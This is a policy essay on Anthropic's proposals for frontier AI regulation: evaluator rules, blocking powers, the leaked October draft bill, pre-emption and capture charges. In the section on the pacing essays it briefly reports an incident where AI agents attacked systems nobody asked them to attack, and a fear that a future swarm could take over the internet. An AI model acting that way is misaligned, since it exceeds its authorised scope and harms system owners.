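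The new evidence was strongest for cyberattacks, and Amodei's case on the other risks was still partly a forecast. A forecast is a reasonable basis for a law about catastrophes, but Anthropic had been forecasting biological and autonomy risks since 2023, which weakens the argument for having waited. Transparency laws probably had little to do with producing the new evidence, because it came from Anthropic's own model and the company was already publishing test results before SB 53 required it to.

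Amodei based his proposal for regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test powerful models for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

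The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published with the essay, would apply the rules to any company that developed models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and the spending test would cover a heavily funded developer that had not yet earned much.

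Companies would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to start bringing in an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted reports. It would publish its own view of the risks and of whether the company's redactions were justified. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

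The framework would ban false statements and fine companies that failed to carry out evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Any theft of a covered model's weights would count as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The whistleblower provisions would protect contractors and cover reports of serious public safety risks. Two years earlier, Anthropic had wanted to leave both out of SB 1047's protections.

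The framework was more tentative than Amodei's essay about the power to block releases. It said there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but listed several possible approaches and suggested that policymakers could start with a lighter one. In the approach it described most fully, an agency could act if a company had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or lacked enough time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

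Anthropic's framework is less strict than aircraft certification because a developer would not need an evaluator's approval before each release. An agency might discover that a model was dangerous only after people had started using it. Anthropic also suggested optional limits on the agency's power, such as requiring it to seek any remedy in court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

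### The two essays on pacing

Amodei went further in the autumn, in two essays with nearly the same title. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, dates *We Must Pace the Frontier* to 12 September 2026 and *Part 2* to 30 November. References to the essay from before 20 October must therefore be to the September one.

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He warned against dismissing the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less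 severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating among democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The five measures come from the November essay, in which Amodei set out an early outline for legislation:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
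- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or licensed outside body would test frontier models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
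- **Pacing.** The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes this as blocking models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities.

The biggest change since June was to extend blocking power to training and internal use. If a dangerous model can escape its developer's control or speed up development of its successors, it can do harm before release, so a law that can only block releases would act too late.

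The speed limit may achieve less than Amodei hopes. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because companies could keep doing research with their previous model, which would be only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but this reasoning is convincing. The wait would still give evaluators time to examine each new model, which may be its more useful effect.

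### A weak safety framework under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has spent $300 million training a model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under its safety framework, its own staff will spend one day trying to get the model to help with biological weapons, and no outsider will test the model. The developer publishes this framework, follows it and reports the results honestly. Nobody has been harmed.

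| Rules | Before any harm | If the weak framework contributes to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | No penalty | Lawsuits under existing law |
| Anthropic's July 2024 version of SB 1047 | No penalty, unless a catastrophe is imminent | Liability for defects that materially contributed |
| SB 53 | No penalty if the framework covers all ten subjects | Duty to report the incident; lawsuits under existing law |
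| June 2026 framework, with agency review | Possible fines or a ban on further releases if an assessment finds a significant catastrophic risk | Same agency powers; lawsuits under existing law |

Under SB 53, the developer's lawyers would mostly need to check that the framework was complete. The law requires the company to describe how it approaches using third parties to assess risks, and a court might have to decide whether "we don't use them" meets that requirement.

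In July 2024 Anthropic proposed linking liability to the quality of a company's protocol. SB 53 also lacks this link, so it relies mainly on customers, journalists and legislators to read the framework and object. In November 2026 Amodei rejected the view that liability alone was enough and called for regulation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed because he thought liability did not give companies the right incentives.

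Only the June 2026 framework might stop this developer before anyone gets hurt, and only if legislators chose to include agency review. Without that review, the developer would have to hire an independent evaluator and accept published criticism, but it could ignore the advice. Even with agency review, the developer would not be in violation just for having a weak framework of its own. Someone would also have to find that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. If legislators also barred the agency from acting on its own assessment, the agency could do nothing about a danger that its staff had spotted but the evaluator had missed.

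## Regulatory capture: two opposite charges and the replies

Much of the modern discussion of regulatory capture stems from *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, published in 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by using it to keep out new competitors. This challenged the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He tested his idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, and found that they tended to be stricter where trucks were a bigger threat to the railways.

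Regulatory capture now means regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies, or some of them, instead of the public. Opponents of regulation accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules that burden its rivals, while advocates of stricter rules accuse it of seeking weak rules that would block stronger ones. The two charges need different evidence, although one law could do both if it were expensive for small companies to follow but easy for Anthropic, and if it barred the states from going further.

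### The charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

The investor Marc Andreessen had made a broader version of the argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. In his view, the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used its AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded by accusing people seeking regulatory capture of spreading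 dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

The charge holds only if Anthropic influences the rules, the rules cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic, and Anthropic wants them for that reason.

Anthropic clearly has influence. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of a December 2026 post on X in which Amodei said he had personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047 and written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. An earlier and stronger Anthropic draft contributed to SB 53, and the company later pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

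"Principally responsible" is still an exaggeration. Senator Wiener and three advocacy groups produced SB 1047, and Anthropic's first major intervention was to ask them to weaken it.

The evidence on cost is mixed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The law was therefore cheap for Anthropic, as the charge predicts, but also fairly cheap for its biggest rivals. A large developer that had never published a safety framework would pay more to comply.

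SB 53 mostly exempts startups. In his reply to Sacks in October 2025, Amodei pointed out that the law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. The exemption is the better argument, because startups that buy Claude are different from those that train competing models. Wiener had given a similar answer to critics of SB 1047, stressing that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

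Among covered companies, fixed costs weigh more on the smaller ones. If testing and paperwork cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Neither Sacks nor Amodei estimated the real cost, although their disagreement partly depends on it.

The exemptions do less to answer the complaint about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, argues that mandatory outside testing and rules for protecting model weights would together put pressure on open releases. A frontier company can afford to comply, but most publishers of open weights cannot, and Amodei did not address this.

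A small publisher would fall below the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's framework. But small companies often build on open models from large companies, which the framework could cover. If testing discouraged large companies from releasing those models, some small companies might have to buy access to a closed model such as Claude instead.

The rule could make Anthropic money and still be justified, though, because there is a safety reason to treat open models differently. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no government order can recall every copy. A test of whether safeguards are adequate will therefore be harder for an open model to pass, even if the people who wrote the test had no interest in protecting Anthropic.

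If strict rules benefited the leading AI companies, one would expect those companies to support them. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Amodei writes in his post that all the big companies disliked it far more than they dislike most legislation. He also says that SB 53's drafters had to compromise to keep at least one large AI company besides Anthropic neutral. This resistance is good evidence against a general conspiracy of large companies, but it doesn't rule out a benefit specific to Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful developer and might gain more than its rivals from a law that rewards care.

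Axios predicted that Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would bring new accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and argued that it was trying to set the terms of a debate that Congress was conducting largely without it. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, said that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

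A company can have a commercial interest in a policy and also believe in it, so timing is weak evidence of motive. In 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had less of a position to protect, Amodei told senators that Congress could require tests before release.

In his December post, Amodei said he had read public choice economics, the field to which Stigler's theory belongs, to see whether the accusation was fair. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. He did not explain in the post where the critics' economics goes wrong. He also said that one investor had made an extreme, mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose SB 1047 outright.

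### Political spending

Both sides have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the spending on the November 2026 elections. In June 2026 Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses.

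Anthropic's donation shows that it seeks political influence. Investors and an executive at a rival company, who wanted lighter rules, gave more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the established AI industry is using regulation to shut out newcomers. Stigler's theory applies to both sides, since a company can profit from avoiding rules as well as from having them imposed.

The charge would be much more convincing if internal documents showed Anthropic choosing thresholds for their effect on competitors, or if the company began asking for licences that small developers could not afford. In 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities by systematically querying it. Some AI researchers already suspect that Anthropic's campaign against Chinese companies is anticompetitive and that its real aim is a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would directly remove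 cheap competitors, so Anthropic would need strong safety evidence to justify asking for one.

The charge would be weaker if Anthropic supported rules that hurt it more than its rivals. The industry-wide speed limit that Amodei proposed in November 2026 might be such a rule, because it would restrain a company at the frontier. But it could also preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

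### The draft bill of October 2026

The opposite charge became much more serious on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the bill represented the company's June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

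Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had put forward in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Department most of the responsibility for overseeing frontier AI, as Anthropic's draft did. The two differ mainly in how much the department could do.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
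|---|---|---|
| Risk that justifies blocking a model | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Same figures, but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and some crimes committed without human oversight |
| Who can block it | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
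| Evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves | Need a licence and must show independence from the AI industry |
| New standards | Only Congress can set them | The department sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely displaced; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Largely displaced, without the extra limit on suspensions |

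The procedure for blocking a model matters more than the figures of 50 people and $1 billion that some early coverage concentrated on. The FRONTIER Act has the same figures, and both bills follow California law. The risk of harm on that scale is enough to meet a threshold of this kind, even if nobody has died.

To block a model under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the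 court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a one in ten chance of helping someone cause a disaster within weeks. The developer can show the court exactly how much revenue it would lose and how many customers depend on the model. The department has to argue from a disputed forecast, and the judge need not give any weight to its expertise. A careful judge might still block the model, but the draft makes the developer's case easier to win.

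Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought courts would probably find it harder to restrict a frontier model under the draft than under existing law, because states would lose the power to restrict models over catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model either. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, disputed part of this, saying that the draft left export controls and the government's other national security powers in place.

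The evaluators were the other main weakness. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who predicted that without licensing they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Developers would hire their own evaluators under the FRONTIER Act too, but an evaluator could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. Self-certification falls well short of what Amodei had suggested in June, which was that a government agency, or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, should do the testing.

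Hashim did credit the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act: good provisions on security at AI companies, and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. It would require a licensed evaluator only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The department could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

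Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. He and Zvi Mowshowitz also saw fear of the government as a more specific motive. Earlier in 2026, an export control order from the Trump administration had led Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos and Fable 5, offline for everyone. After that experience, even a company that cares a great deal about safety has good reason to want a judge to check the Commerce Secretary's power. But a bill written to protect one company from an erratic administration would still apply under a competent one, and it would protect every reckless developer too.

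### Anthropic's replies

Cimino responded on X within days, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduced and answered much of what he wrote. Cimino said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its framework in legislative form, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped for. He agreed that the standard for blocking a model must not be "so high that the power never gets used". He was also open to revisiting the thresholds taken from California law. But he defended a role for the courts as a protection against abuse, comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

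Mowshowitz replied that these are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power or threaten to use it, but thought a formal procedure would be better than the government's improvised handling of Fable 5. An evaluator chosen by the developer might also be the government's only source of information inside the company.

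Amodei defended court review in his December post, arguing that an agency that can block models at will has no need to develop a rigorous process and may end up approving too much. He argued that an agency that has to justify its decisions to a court tends to be more careful and, in practice, stricter. He warned safety advocates not to assume that whatever sounds lenient is meant to protect Anthropic.

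Amodei's argument reasonably supports making officials give reasons, but the FRONTIER Act already does that. Before issuing a final emergency order, the Commerce Secretary would have to state its factual basis in writing and, if the department had published relevant methods, include a technical assessment that applied them. The bill also allows orders to be set aside or suspended after they take effect. Amodei's argument doesn't explain why a dangerous model should stay available while the department tries to persuade a judge, or why the judge should hear only about the harm of blocking it.

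Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes with the draft. He said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a finished bill, and that its pre-emption provisions were too broad. He said he had not read the draft because it was a quick attempt to be helpful, not a serious push to pass a law. By contrast, he had spent hours a day for several weeks on the text of SB 1047.

That makes it less likely that Amodei deliberately set out to weaken federal law, but it is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. Legislators who received the draft could not have known that Amodei had not read it. If they had copied its language into a bill, the effect would have been the same.

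### Pre-emption from 2024 to 2026

Much of the anger was about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Companies usually like it because one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. Advocates of stricter rules can lose existing state laws and get a weaker federal law in return.

Anthropic's position on federal pre-emption of state AI laws has always been conditional, but the condition has changed. In October 2024 it preferred a federal law that could also pre-empt the states. In June 2025 Amodei argued in The New York Times against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation that Congress was considering. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked for federal transparency rules instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the following month to remove the freeze from the bill. Amodei did not oppose pre-emption in general, though.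 According to *In 10 years, all bets are off*, his federal transparency standard could have superseded state laws.

A year later, Anthropic no longer considered transparency enough. Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company had told Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. In its June 2026 proposals, Anthropic said that this law would have to be at least as strong as its own framework. It wanted pre-emption to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety that fall outside the federal law's safety functions.

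The October draft exempted child safety and civil rights laws, but it would have displaced the catastrophic risk laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic says it helped to pass. The Commerce Department could not have set new standards, so anyone who wanted stricter rules would have had to go back to Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, criticised the draft for this. Hashim quotes Purser as arguing that if Congress is going to displace many state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can "evolve in time".

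Other federal proposals also included pre-emption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, which a safety group criticised as too weak. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, but also to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In offering to trade away state laws, Anthropic was therefore asking for less in return than some legislators already were.

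After the leak, Cimino promised to revise the pre-emption language. He said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. In December Amodei went further, writing that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor and not a ceiling, though "mainly" leaves some room for exceptions. States could then add stricter rules, and Anthropic would give up much of the uniformity that makes pre-emption attractive to companies.

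Amodei said Anthropic would support state and federal bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they matched his November essay. If Anthropic backs licensed evaluators, standards that an agency can update and a real federal floor, even when a weaker bill is available, the charge that it wants to prevent stronger rules will look much less plausible. The October draft will look less like a mistake if Anthropic lobbies against stricter state bills or accepts a federal ceiling in exchange for weak blocking powers.
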